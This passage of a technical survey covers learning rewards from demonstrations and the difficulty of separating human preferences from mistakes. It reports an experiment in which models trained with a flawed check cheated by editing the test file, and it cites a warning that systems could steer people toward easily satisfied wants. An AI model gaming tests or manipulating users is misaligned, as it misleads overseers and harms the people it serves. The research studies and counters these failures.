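| MMLU-Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2 | 43.3 (R-AIRL) | 48.4 |
| MedReason | Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5 | 77.6 (R-AIRL) | 82.8 |

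The checkable reward gave the best result in every row, and Fanconi and colleagues found the same in all nine of their combinations. But RARO scored higher than the checkable reward on Countdown, 75.0 to 71.0 percent, when each model produced several answers and a selection procedure chose one.

Damani and colleagues give more direct evidence that a reward learned from demonstrations can miss correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to fix bugs in Python programs, using 22,000 fixes written by people. When the only reward came from a classifier that distinguished human fixes from the model's, the model learned to make small edits, as people do, but its fixes were no more likely to work. They think this is because a demonstration shows the size of an edit directly but its correctness only indirectly. When unit tests supplied the reward, accuracy rose, but the model tended to rewrite whole programs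 despite instructions not to.

The method, VARL, multiplies the two rewards. A fix that fails the tests gets no reward, and one that passes gets a reward equal to the classifier's estimate of the probability that a person wrote it. The tests raised accuracy from 50 to 65 percent, about as high as when they were the only reward, and the demonstrations kept the edits small.

Demonstrations can also keep a model from exploiting a flawed check. In another experiment, Damani and colleagues used a version of Countdown in which the model could pass by editing the test file. With the flawed check as the only reward, models cheated more than 96 percent of the time, even with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. With VARL, they cheated about 1 percent of the time, and the share of puzzles they solved legitimately rose from 20 to 60 percent.

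Cheating probably did not take over because it is easy to recognise when it is widespread. If 90 percent of the model's passing answers cheat but only 10 percent of the demonstrations do, an ideal classifier gives a cheating answer a score of 0.1 and an honest one 0.9. This does not explain why the model's cheating rate fell below that of the demonstrations. Ten percent of the demonstrations did cheat, so matching them exactly would have kept the rate at 10 percent.

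### Tasks with no check

Inferred rewards matter most for tasks where no program can test the result. Cai and colleagues give analytical writing, open-ended research and financial analysis as examples. They tested RARO on poetry, using about 40,000 published poems as demonstrations and GPT-5 as the judge. A fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters beat the human poem 5.9 percent of the time, and RARO raised this to 25.0 percent. This is a large improvement on cloning, but a model that wrote as well as the human poets would win about half the time. Training was also less stable than on mathematics, and the rewards fluctuated.

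The results for fiction are weaker. Damani and colleagues barely improved their model's win rate against human stories when they used only the classifier's reward. VARL raised it from 2 to 22 percent, but the "check" here was an AI judge's preference between the model's story and a human one. A model optimised for that judge alone won slightly more often, but its stories were less varied, and more than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10 percent of the human ones.

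When the classifier read the full stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories swung widely during training. Training was steadier when the classifier instead read another language model's summaries of each story's plot, style and tone. But someone still had to decide which properties of the human stories were worth matching.

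## Modelling the demonstrator's mistakes

Rankings, declared limits and answer keys give a learner some information about how good a demonstration is. Without them, the learner needs a model of how the demonstrator makes mistakes. Boltzmann rationality is one such model, but a learner that uses it interprets a repeated mistake as a preference.

Lowering β, the learner's confidence in the demonstrator, does not fix this. With β = 0.5 instead of 2, the three choices of "left" in the earlier example give odds of only 4.5 to 1 instead of 403 to 1, but the odds still favour left and would rise again with a few more repeats. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which is about human feedback, criticises earlier methods that set a single β for a whole scenario. If people tend to be biased in that scenario, a low β also gives less weight to the answers that avoided the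 bias.

To correct a systematic mistake, a learner needs to know which way it goes.

### A preference that reverses

Suppose someone values a treat at 6 and a meal at 10, and divides each value by 1 plus the delay before getting it. If the treat is available now and the meal two steps later, the treat is worth 6 and the meal 10/3, or about 3.3, so the person takes the treat. Three steps earlier, the treat was worth 6/4, or 1.5, and the meal 10/6, or about 1.67, so the person preferred the meal. Discounting by this rule is called hyperbolic discounting, and many experiments suggest that it describes people better than the exponential discounting in the standard model.

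Exponential discounting cannot produce this reversal, because each step of delay reduces the value of both options by the same fraction. With γ = 0.9, the meal is worth more than the treat both when the treat is at hand (8.1 against 6) and three steps earlier (5.9 against 4.4). An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 and sees the person take the treat will infer that the treat is worth at least 81 percent as much as the meal. An observer who assumes no discounting will infer that it is worth more than the meal. A system that acted on that inference might order the treat in advance, when the person would have ordered the meal.

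Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a person who divides a reward t steps away by t + 1. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit at the step after that is 30. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys the membership. Once they have it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. It isn't obvious whether the mistake is buying the membership or skipping the exercise, and "the best policy" for such a person has more than one reasonable meaning. Skalse and Abate also prove that behaviour generally reveals too little about the reward to identify the optimal policy, even if the learner has the right model of the discounting.

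### Inferring preferences, beliefs and temptation together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a model that can attribute a choice to a preference, a false belief or a temptation. The model describes a person by how much they value each option, what they believe about the world, how steeply they discount future outcomes and how noisy their choices are. It divides the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd, where a larger k means steeper discounting, and then applies the usual exponential choice rule.

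A person who discounts in this way may or may not foresee their reversals. A *Naive* person expects their current preferences to last, so they set out for the meal, reach the treat on the way and take it. A *Sophisticated* person foresees the reversal and looks for a route that avoids the treat. If this detour adds half a step, the meal is worth 10/6.5, or about 1.54, from the starting point. That is still slightly more than the treat's 1.5, so they take the detour.

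The learner starts with a range of possible values for each part of the description and updates them all together by Bayes' rule. Suppose a person is known to be Naive, to have k = 1 and to make no random errors. If they set out for the meal when they are three steps from the treat, the meal's value divided by 6 must exceed the treat's value divided by 4, so the meal is worth more than 1.5 treats. If they then take the treat, the meal's value divided by 3 must be less than the treat's value, so the meal is worth less than 3 treats.

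Evans and colleagues applied the model to short stories about a person looking for lunch in a small town. In one, the person takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian café but turns into a doughnut shop on the way, although another branch of the same shop was closer to the start. The model infers that the person either chooses very noisily or is Naive and values the café somewhat more than the doughnuts. In another, the person reaches the café by a long route that avoids the doughnut shop. The person could be Sophisticated and avoiding temptation. If a noodle shop on the route was closed, the person could also have wanted noodles and not known about the closure.

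In a third case, the person ate doughnuts twice and ate at the café once, taking the long route there. Counting choices would suggest that the person preferred doughnuts, but the model gave a 59 percent probability that they preferred the café. Evans and colleagues asked 50 people the same question, and 54 percent chose the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split and is weak evidence that people make the same inference as the model. It is better evidence that many people do not simply count choices.

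The other experiments compared explanations. When 120 people knew that the character had accurate information and had seen the character go to the café before, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. Another 71 people, who lacked that background, more often mentioned false beliefs or simple preferences, as the model also predicted. However, the experiments show how people explain a fictional character's behaviour, and people's explanations can be wrong. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

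People also make mistakes because they fail to notice things. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) model drivers who consider only some of the objects on the road when planning. A driver is more likely to attend to a set of objects if the set is small and leads to a good plan, but habits also matter. Someone who learned to drive in southern California may ignore ice, and an AI that assumes drivers notice everything could infer that this driver doesn't mind skidding.

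Banerjee and colleagues knew the reward and inferred only the habits of 1,000 simulated drivers, using 125 recorded runs for each. They recovered a habit of ignoring traffic cones more accurately than a habit of ignoring parked cars. Hitting a parked car carried such a large penalty that drivers usually attended to parked cars despite the habit, so their behaviour gave little evidence of it.

### Learning the bias from data

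A learner that models one bias can infer the wrong preferences when the person has a different one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that attributed this to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

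Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias instead of choosing one in advance. They call the whole process that turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including any errors, the *planner*. Their planner was a neural network that took a map and a reward function and produced a policy. If the rewards are known, training can fit the network to the person's behaviour. Once the network is trained, the same technique can find the rewards that best explain new behaviour.

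Inferring a demonstrator's mistakes along with their rewards requires further assumptions, because for any reward function, some planner would produce the observed behaviour. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, then tried two additions to this assumption. In the first, they used the person's known rewards in 7,000 tasks to learn the planner, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In the second, they used no known rewards but assumed that the person was close to optimal. They started with a network trained to imitate a simulated perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

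They tested both versions on 12 simulated demonstrators moving around a grid. One was perfect, five had a bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were noisy versions of these. The table shows the reward a perfect planner would obtain using the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. The first four columns of results use the neural network. The last column replaces it with an exact calculation that assumes a nearly perfect demonstrator.

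| Demonstrator | Assume perfect | Assume Boltzmann | Learn bias, some rewards known | Learn bias, no rewards known | Exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Random noise only | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Naive with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

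Learning the bias worked better on average than either fixed assumption. But Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy hurt performance more than learning the bias helped it. For the perfect demonstrator, the exact calculation reached 98.1 percent, while the version with some known rewards reached 86.9 percent. The exact calculation was also best for every biased demonstrator without noise, even though its assumption was wrong. With noise, it often failed badly, so their conclusion holds only for demonstrators whose mistakes are consistent.

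The second version depended entirely on the assumption that the person was close to optimal. When Shah and colleagues left out the initial training on a perfect planner, its score fell to 2.6 percent, but it correctly predicted 72 percent of the perfect demonstrator's actions on new maps, compared with 64 percent with that training. It had found a planner and a reward function that together fitted the behaviour well, although the reward function was almost worthless. A learner can therefore predict a person's actions accurately without having correctly inferred what they want.

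### What a known mistake can reveal

The Naive person's lapse put an upper limit on the value of the meal. If someone who doesn't discount had walked past the treat to the meal, we would learn only that the meal was worth more. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that mistakes often reveal more about preferences than rational choices do. They simulated people with eight kinds of error, including short-sightedness, optimism about chance events and an exaggerated sense of control. In small random tasks, seven of the eight made the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did, at least at some strengths. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses.

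In one example, a driver has to merge into traffic. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges between two other cars, however much they care about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed starts to overtake by going off the road, while one who cares less merges normally. The learner began by assigning a probability of 25 percent to each of four possible reward functions. After watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead, it typically still assigned about 25 percent to the true one, compared with about 50 percent after watching a driver who planned three steps ahead.

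To make these gains, the learner needs the right model of the error. When Chan and colleagues' learner wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In one case, a short-sighted person goes to a small reward nearby because a larger one is beyond their planning horizon, and the learner infers that the distant reward is not much larger. The model did not have to be exact, though. Assuming the right kind of error at the wrong strength, or a slightly different kind of short-sightedness, was often much better than assuming random noise.

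Someone who is still learning a task can also reveal more about their preferences than an expert. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives an example in which a person chooses between two actions and gets an apple or a banana at random, whichever action they take. An expert knows this and has no reason to favour either action, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they prefer. A beginner doesn't yet know this, so if they get an apple and repeat the action, they probably prefer apples, and if they switch, they probably prefer bananas.

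In a larger test with 25 possible reward functions, beginners revealed more about the true reward than experts when choices were noisy, but less when they were not. When a learner mistook a beginner for an expert, the probability it assigned to the true reward was barely above the initial 4 percent after 181 attempts. The earliest attempts misled it most, which is a good reason to let people practise before recording them.

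In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied how much an observer can be sure of learning from a beginner. They first assume only that the person's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. In a task with a single repeated choice, the observer can then predict that the person's last choice is the best option. The observer's total regret is at most the person's plus 1, so if the person loses 50 points over 1,000 choices, the observer loses at most 51.

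This rule copies the person one step late, so it does no better than they do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that, under the same assumption, no method is guaranteed to learn how much better one option is than another. An observer might learn that a courier prefers route A but not how much extra time the courier would accept to avoid a jolt, which it would need to know if A closed. If the person instead settles into Boltzmann-rational behaviour, the observer can work out how strong these preferences are from how often the person chooses each option.

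### How wrong the model can be

Skalse and Abate argue that fully explaining how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science. Any model that a learner can use will therefore be wrong to some extent. If small errors in the model caused only small errors in the inferred reward, advances in psychology would steadily improve the inferences.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a learner can get a demonstrator's reward badly wrong even when the demonstrator behaves almost exactly as the learner's model predicts. Their result covers tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how far to turn a steering wheel. In these tasks, such a demonstrator is possible for any recording and any assumed model, and the error can be arbitrarily large if the range of possible rewards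 is unlimited.

For example, suppose an action is a number between 0 and 1, and some people like low numbers while others like high ones. The learner sees someone choose 0.9 and infers that they like high numbers. But people who like low numbers have a quirk that makes them a billion times more likely than the learner's model predicts to choose a number in a certain interval around 0.9. The interval is only a trillionth wide, so the quirk affects about one choice in a thousand, and the model is nearly right. However, the recorded choice is one of those exceptions, and the person likes low numbers. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice because the quirk has to coincide exactly with the recorded actions.

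They also prove a more encouraging result. Let θ* be the true weights in the reward function, θ̃ the inferred weights, π* the person's real policy and π̃ the policy the learner assumes. Then, on average over possible recordings,

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. The average on the right is over the situations the person encounters. The constant c describes how sharply an action's log-probability curves as the weights change. If c = 4 and the average divergence is 0.02, the squared error is at most 0.01, so the distance is at most 0.1. Because the bound is on the squared error, halving the maximum distance requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

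The proof requires that exactly one set of weights fits the behaviour best. It also requires *strong log-concavity*, which roughly means that if changing a weight has made an action less likely, changing it further in the same direction must not make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy this condition, but they also give a simple navigation task that does not.

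Even when these conditions hold, the bound can be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues derive a limit on the divergence for short-sighted people. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.9 and a true one of 0.8, that limit is 40. By comparison, the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 99 percent of the time is 1.6. In their simulations, though, the error grew more slowly than the divergence.

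Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic. They prove that an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can produce an error in the inferred reward close to 1 on the distance scale described earlier, where 1 means that two rewards rank policies in opposite ways. This result holds for Boltzmann rationality and any other model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward.

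A choice between left and right shows how this can happen. With β = 1, someone who values left 0.01 points more than right goes left 50.25 percent of the time, while someone with the opposite preference goes left 49.75 percent of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the model is enough to confuse the two.

Skalse and Abate also show that if the learner is even slightly wrong about the person's discount factor or the transition probabilities, the inferred reward can be about as far from the true one as an unrelated reward would be. This happens because the hidden rewards that potential shaping and S′-redistribution allow no longer cancel, as when the environment changes. But an error in β is harmless if the rest of the model is right, because it does not change how the inferred reward ranks policies.

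The two groups' theorems do not contradict each other because they rest on different assumptions.

| | Hong and colleagues' bound | Skalse and Abate's results |
|---|---|---|
| What the result covers | The average error over recordings, for one true reward | The worst error over all the rewards considered |
| Rewards that fit equally well | Exactly one best fit | Usually many |
| Distance between rewards | Difference between the weights | Difference in how they rank policies |
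| Condition on the behaviour | Strong log-concavity | Smooth change with the reward, or exact cancelling of hidden rewards |

The choice of distance measure alone can determine whether an error counts as small or large. In the left-or-right example, the two preferences differ by only 0.02 points, so the error is tiny by Hong and colleagues' measure but the largest possible by Skalse and Abate's. A person who is almost indifferent loses only 0.01 points from one wrong turn, but a system that optimises the wrong preference makes the wrong turn every time. Skalse and Abate point out that rewards that differ only slightly in their numbers can rank policies in opposite ways.

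Skalse and Abate also object that a unique best fit is rare in practice. The objection is serious when the reward can be any function of states and actions, because potential shaping then always provides other rewards that fit equally well. It is weaker when the reward has only a few weights on known features. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is still among them. Better models of people are therefore most likely to help in narrow tasks with a short, trustworthy list of features. For a large neural-network reward, we can't assume that a nearly right model of the person will help.

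### Tests on people

Most of this evidence comes from simulated demonstrators because, as Chan and colleagues explain, a researcher can't test whether a learner has inferred someone's reward correctly without knowing what that reward is. Asking the person doesn't solve the problem, because the researcher would still have to make assumptions about how biases affect the answer.

Hong and colleagues avoided this difficulty by giving people a goal. Ten people played Lunar Lander, in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position. The players generally did not allow enough for gravity, so when the pad was off to one side, they tended to crash before reaching it. A learner that assumed they were flying skilfully could therefore infer the wrong position.

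The researchers trained a clone on all ten players' flights and treated it as the true human policy. They then gave the learner models that mixed this clone with a near-optimal policy in different proportions. The learner located the pad more accurately as the clone's share of the model increased, and small errors in the model did not cause sudden large errors in the result.

This supports Hong and colleagues' optimism, but the test was easy. The learner had to infer only one number, and every model it used was a blend of near-optimal flying and the correct model. A model built from psychological theory could be wrong in ways that no such blend would be.

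More recent work uses more realistic settings, but not always human demonstrators. Banerjee and colleagues also tested their method on real traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the driverless-car company, but the drivers whose attention they inferred were trained by reinforcement learning. When people are assigned a goal, as in Lunar Lander, researchers can check whether a model captures clumsy steering. But nobody has assigned a goal to someone who keeps stopping for doughnuts, so this kind of test can't establish whether that person is giving in to temptation or simply likes doughnuts.

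## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

The doubt about the person who keeps stopping for doughnuts applies to behaviour in general, and it remains even if the learner knows everything the person would ever do.

### The easy goal inference problem

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano isolates this difficulty by imagining a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete copy of a person's policy, a table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner can already predict the person perfectly, so more observation would not help it. Its task is to "find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano calls this version of the problem easy because it removes the practical obstacles of gathering and processing data, but he considers even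 this far from solved.

The argument runs as follows:

1. To do better than a person, a system must sometimes act differently from that person.
2. A more accurate model of the person does not show when to act differently. Following a perfectly accurate model means copying the person exactly.
3. The system therefore needs a model of the person's mistakes, which separates the behaviour it should keep from the behaviour it should discard.
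4. Predictive accuracy cannot pick out the right model of mistakes, because two such models can disagree about which actions are mistakes and still predict the same actions.

A perfect copy of an expert could think for a week about a question that the expert had to answer in an hour. This seems to be an exception to the first step, but anyone who prefers the slower answer assumes that longer thought corrects more mistakes than it introduces, which is already a claim about where mistakes come from.

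Christiano expects a model of human mistakes to be about as hard to write down as a complete model of human behaviour. Existing error models mostly add random noise to good decisions, whereas real decisions come from many interacting processes shaped by evolution. The most principled answer to what the brain is optimising might be reproductive success, which is not what people mean by their values.

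### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove the fourth step in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is the planner that turns it into a policy. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. One such planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives. So even complete knowledge of the policy rules out no reward function.

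Suppose a courier always delivers the parcel, but always by a road that takes 30 minutes, although another road, just as smooth, takes 20. Perhaps the courier likes the slow road, or perhaps the courier wants to be quick but learned the route when the fast road was closed and never checked whether it had reopened.

Armstrong and Mindermann also build three compatible but plainly implausible pairs, which they call degenerate. Let R_π be a reward function that gives 1 for doing what the person does in each state and 0 for anything else.

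- An *indifferent* planner, which always outputs π, goes with a reward of zero everywhere.
- A *greedy* planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, goes with R_π.
- An *anti-greedy* planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, goes with −R_π.

All five explanations of the courier predict the same behaviour, but a system that optimised the inferred rewards would act very differently.

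| Planner | Reward function | What the system would do |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the best action | Favours the slow road and delivery | Take the slow road and deliver |
| Follows an old habit on the road | Favours speed and delivery | Take the fast road and deliver |
| Indifferent | Zero everywhere | Anything |
| Greedy | 1 for whatever the courier does | Take the slow road and deliver |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for whatever the courier does | Take the fast road and keep the parcel |

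Watching the courier in more towns would not help, because each of these pairs can match the courier's behaviour in every town. New environments do narrow down the reward when the learner assumes that the demonstrator is rational.

Bayes' rule doesn't help either, because the probability of a policy given a reward depends on the probability of each planner. Suppose the learner considers only two planners, one that picks the road the courier prefers and one that picks the other, and starts with even odds on which road that is. If it gives the first planner a probability of 90 percent, after one trip on the slow road it will be 90 percent sure that the courier prefers that road. After a thousand more trips it will still be 90 percent sure, because that figure comes entirely from its prior on planners.

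The same ambiguity makes it hard to define manipulation. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an earlier essay by Armstrong, describes an agent that changes from pressing one button to pressing another when an outsider flips a switch. The switch may have changed what the agent wants, or it may have stopped the agent from pursuing its original goal. Similarly, someone who buys a product after seeing a manipulative advert could be a rational person who likes the product, or could be failing to act on unchanged preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a system could raise its expected reward by steering people towards wants that are easy to satisfy.

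How much could a system lose by optimising the wrong reward? Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and others about corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy the system follows, under some reward function its regret is at least half the largest regret possible:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Let R be the reward function with the widest gap, M, between the best and worst possible returns. A policy that falls short of the best by x under R is M − x above the worst. Under −R the best and worst policies swap places, so the same policy falls short by M − x. The two shortfalls add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more.

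If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the only choice is between two roads, the largest possible regret is 2. A system that always takes the same road could have a regret of 2, and one that tosses a coin could have an average regret of 1. No policy can guarantee an average regret below 1. However, this is the worst case over all reward functions, including absurd ones, and the result would be much less worrying if there were a reason to rule those out.

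### Why simplicity does not settle it

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. They argue that, by this measure, Occam's razor favours the degenerate pairs over the one we want.

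They first prove that the degenerate pairs are almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair. Running the planner on the reward function in any compatible pair produces the policy, and a short extra program can then turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. So if the simplest compatible pair takes a million bits and the conversion takes 200, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,200 bits.

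They then argue that a pair most people would find reasonable is much more complex. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. This is *anchoring*, the influence of an irrelevant number on a judgement. A reasonable pair has to specify how much of each offer came from anchoring and how much from taste, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Degenerate pairs don't need this detail, since under the first two, for instance, the person never makes a mistake.

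The second part is only a conjecture, and the conclusion depends on it. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a pair can be within 200 bits of the simplest and still be far less probable. If the shortest program for the courier's behaviour ran a recognisable planner on a recognisable reward function, Occam's razor would favour that pair. The reasonable pair's complexity does not rule this out, because the behaviour is complex too. Still, there is little reason to expect the shortest program for a person's behaviour to divide neatly into values and errors.

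Another of their results does not need the conjecture. The reverse of a planner p is the planner −p, where −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so every reasonable pair has a mirror image with the opposite reward function and almost the same length. For the courier with an old habit, the mirror image combines a reward function that favours slow roads and undelivered parcels with a reversed planner. Two extra minus signs might add 10 bits, which would make the original about 1,000 times as probable. But in a programming language built around minimising rather than maximising, the mirror image could be shorter.

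The whole argument depends on the language, because someone could invent one in which a single symbol stands for the reasonable pair, making that pair the simplest. Switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as applying a planner to a reward function have short programs. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. But choosing a language because it expresses human ideas about bias briefly would not make Occam's razor sufficient, since those ideas would then come from the designer.

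Physics has a similar ambiguity. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, but they could instead use a degenerate explanation, such as an empty starting state and a "law" that lists everything that happens. If the two explanations agree about every possible experiment, they are equally good for prediction. A system meant to improve on the courier, however, needs the division into planner and reward, and more experiments cannot supply it because the complete policy already includes the courier's response to every experiment.

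Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time penalises the greedy pair, which must run the policy once for every available action, but not the indifferent pair, which runs as fast as the policy. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's favours the greedy planner. Even if the planner and reward had to be about equally complex, a mixture that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in others could qualify.

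### Judgements, words and brains

People routinely distinguish each other's mistakes from their preferences, and they often agree. Almost everyone regards anchoring as a bias, not as a desire to pay prices close to random numbers. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone, which they call *normative assumptions*. In *Normative assumptions: regret*, Armstrong defines one as an assumption that distinguishes between two planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy. No observation can confirm such an assumption, so it is part of the definition of a person's reward, not just a way of discovering that reward.

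Armstrong's companion essay, *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, uses anchoring to show how such assumptions work. Suppose people offer more for a product after hearing a high number in a quiet classroom. Most of us would call that a bias. If they offer more because the seller complimented them, and less because the seller insulted them, it is less clear whether they are biased. If the exchange is also broadcast to the world, changing the offer looks rational. The offers could change in the same way each time, so whether we call the change a bias depends on what we think should matter to a buyer.

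People also agree only up to a point. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

Another possibility is to derive the planner from people's limited time and computing power. Many apparent biases would then be the best use of limited resources, so the courier would keep to the slow road because checking for a better one takes effort. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this could in theory supply a prior over planners, but they think it would be extremely difficult in practice. The version they consider also assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, and they reject that assumption. Even if someone measured how much effort checking takes,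 a courier who likes the slow road would behave the same way as one who thinks checking isn't worth the effort.

Some apparent errors may not be errors. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers a rational person choosing between options they cannot compare. If they weigh their competing aims slightly differently each time, their choices look like those of someone with limited rationality. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and objects to representing human values by a utility function, partly because this neglects values that people cannot measure on a common scale.

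Asking the courier does not by itself solve the problem, because speech is also behaviour, and the complete policy already includes everything the courier would say. An indifferent planner can output "I wish I'd taken the other road" just as it can output a left turn. To use the remark as evidence, the learner has to assume that such remarks tend to be true.

In Armstrong's example, someone receives either a sword or an iPhone and says they are happy with the sword but unhappy with the phone. If the learner assumes that expressions of regret are accurate, it can conclude that the person prefers the sword, but not that they are rational, because they might have wanted to lie about their preference and failed. If the person also repeatedly tries to get the sword, the ordinary explanation, that they want it and are acting rationally, starts to look simpler than the alternatives. Simplicity therefore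 helps once the learner has assumed how people's words relate to their reward. However, people may hide their disappointment when thanking a beloved relative, and a rule that covers all such cases would no longer be simple.

Brain structure could add information that no table of behaviour contains. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who holds a very strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites. Reading Alice's decision procedure would show whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, provided the reader knew what each part represented. Brain activity is not labelled, so a scientist would have to decide which activity counts as wanting and which as believing.

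### How few assumptions might be enough

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few normative assumptions would let a learner infer the rest from data. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic case in which someone labels a few examples, such as "anchoring is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational". The learner forms rough categories of preference, belief and bias from these labels. It can then read psychology papers and fiction as information about people, instead of just more behaviour to predict, and use them to refine the categories.

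In the pessimistic case, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few labels to separate them. Armstrong argues that anchoring resembles a taste more than it resembles hindsight bias or racial bias, so "bias" may not be one natural category. In that case, the learner would do well near its labelled examples and make large errors elsewhere. Reading more human writing might not help the learner, because people write for readers who already know roughly what a preference is.

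Nobody has shown which case is closer to the truth. Language models trained on a great deal of human writing can often label biases much as people do, which favours the optimistic case. But a system that relied on those labels would assume that the judgements in the writing were right, even in situations the writers had not considered.

In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. People often discount the future more steeply in their actions than in their stated preferences. If the underlying preferences are the same in both, the difference must come from bias. This comparison could reduce the number of labels needed, but someone would still have to decide whether the action or the approval better reflects those preferences, and a bias that affects both would remain hidden.

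### Results from 2026

Recent work reaches similar conclusions for kinds of data that AI developers use. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studies comparisons, in which a person chooses the better of two answers. In Xing's model,

log-odds of choosing the first answer = default + attention × true difference in value

The default covers tendencies such as favouring a familiar format, and attention measures how well the person notices the real difference between the answers. If people choose the first answer 73 percent of the time, the log-odds are 1. With attention at 1 and no default, this means the first answer is better by 1 point. With the same attention, people would choose it just as often if it were worse by 1 point and had a default of 2 in its favour.

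Xing proves that any set of true values can fit any set of choice rates, given suitable defaults. A prior over rewards, a larger model or more comparisons can't solve this alone. Assuming that all defaults are zero helps, because the majority's choice then shows which answer is better, though not by how much, since attention may vary between pairs. An even split could mean that two answers are equally good or that people missed an important difference.

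*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from whether each choice succeeds, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose the user notices every success but mistakes half of all failures for successes. An option that succeeds 40 percent of the time will then seem to succeed 40 + 30 = 70 percent of the time, so the user will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose option does succeed 70 percent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method based only on the choices can tell such users apart better than guessing.

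They also find a case where intervening helps. A user with confirmation bias who already expects an option to succeed discounts its failures. If the observer secretly makes the option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user will give it up, while a user with a strong enough bias will probably keep choosing it. The observer can calculate in advance how many failures are enough. Whether watching alone could reveal this bias remains an open question.

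This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the observer already assumes that the user wants successes and learns in one of two known ways. Without that assumption, persistence has other explanations. A courier who keeps taking a slow road after ten late deliveries may be ignoring the evidence, or may like the road.

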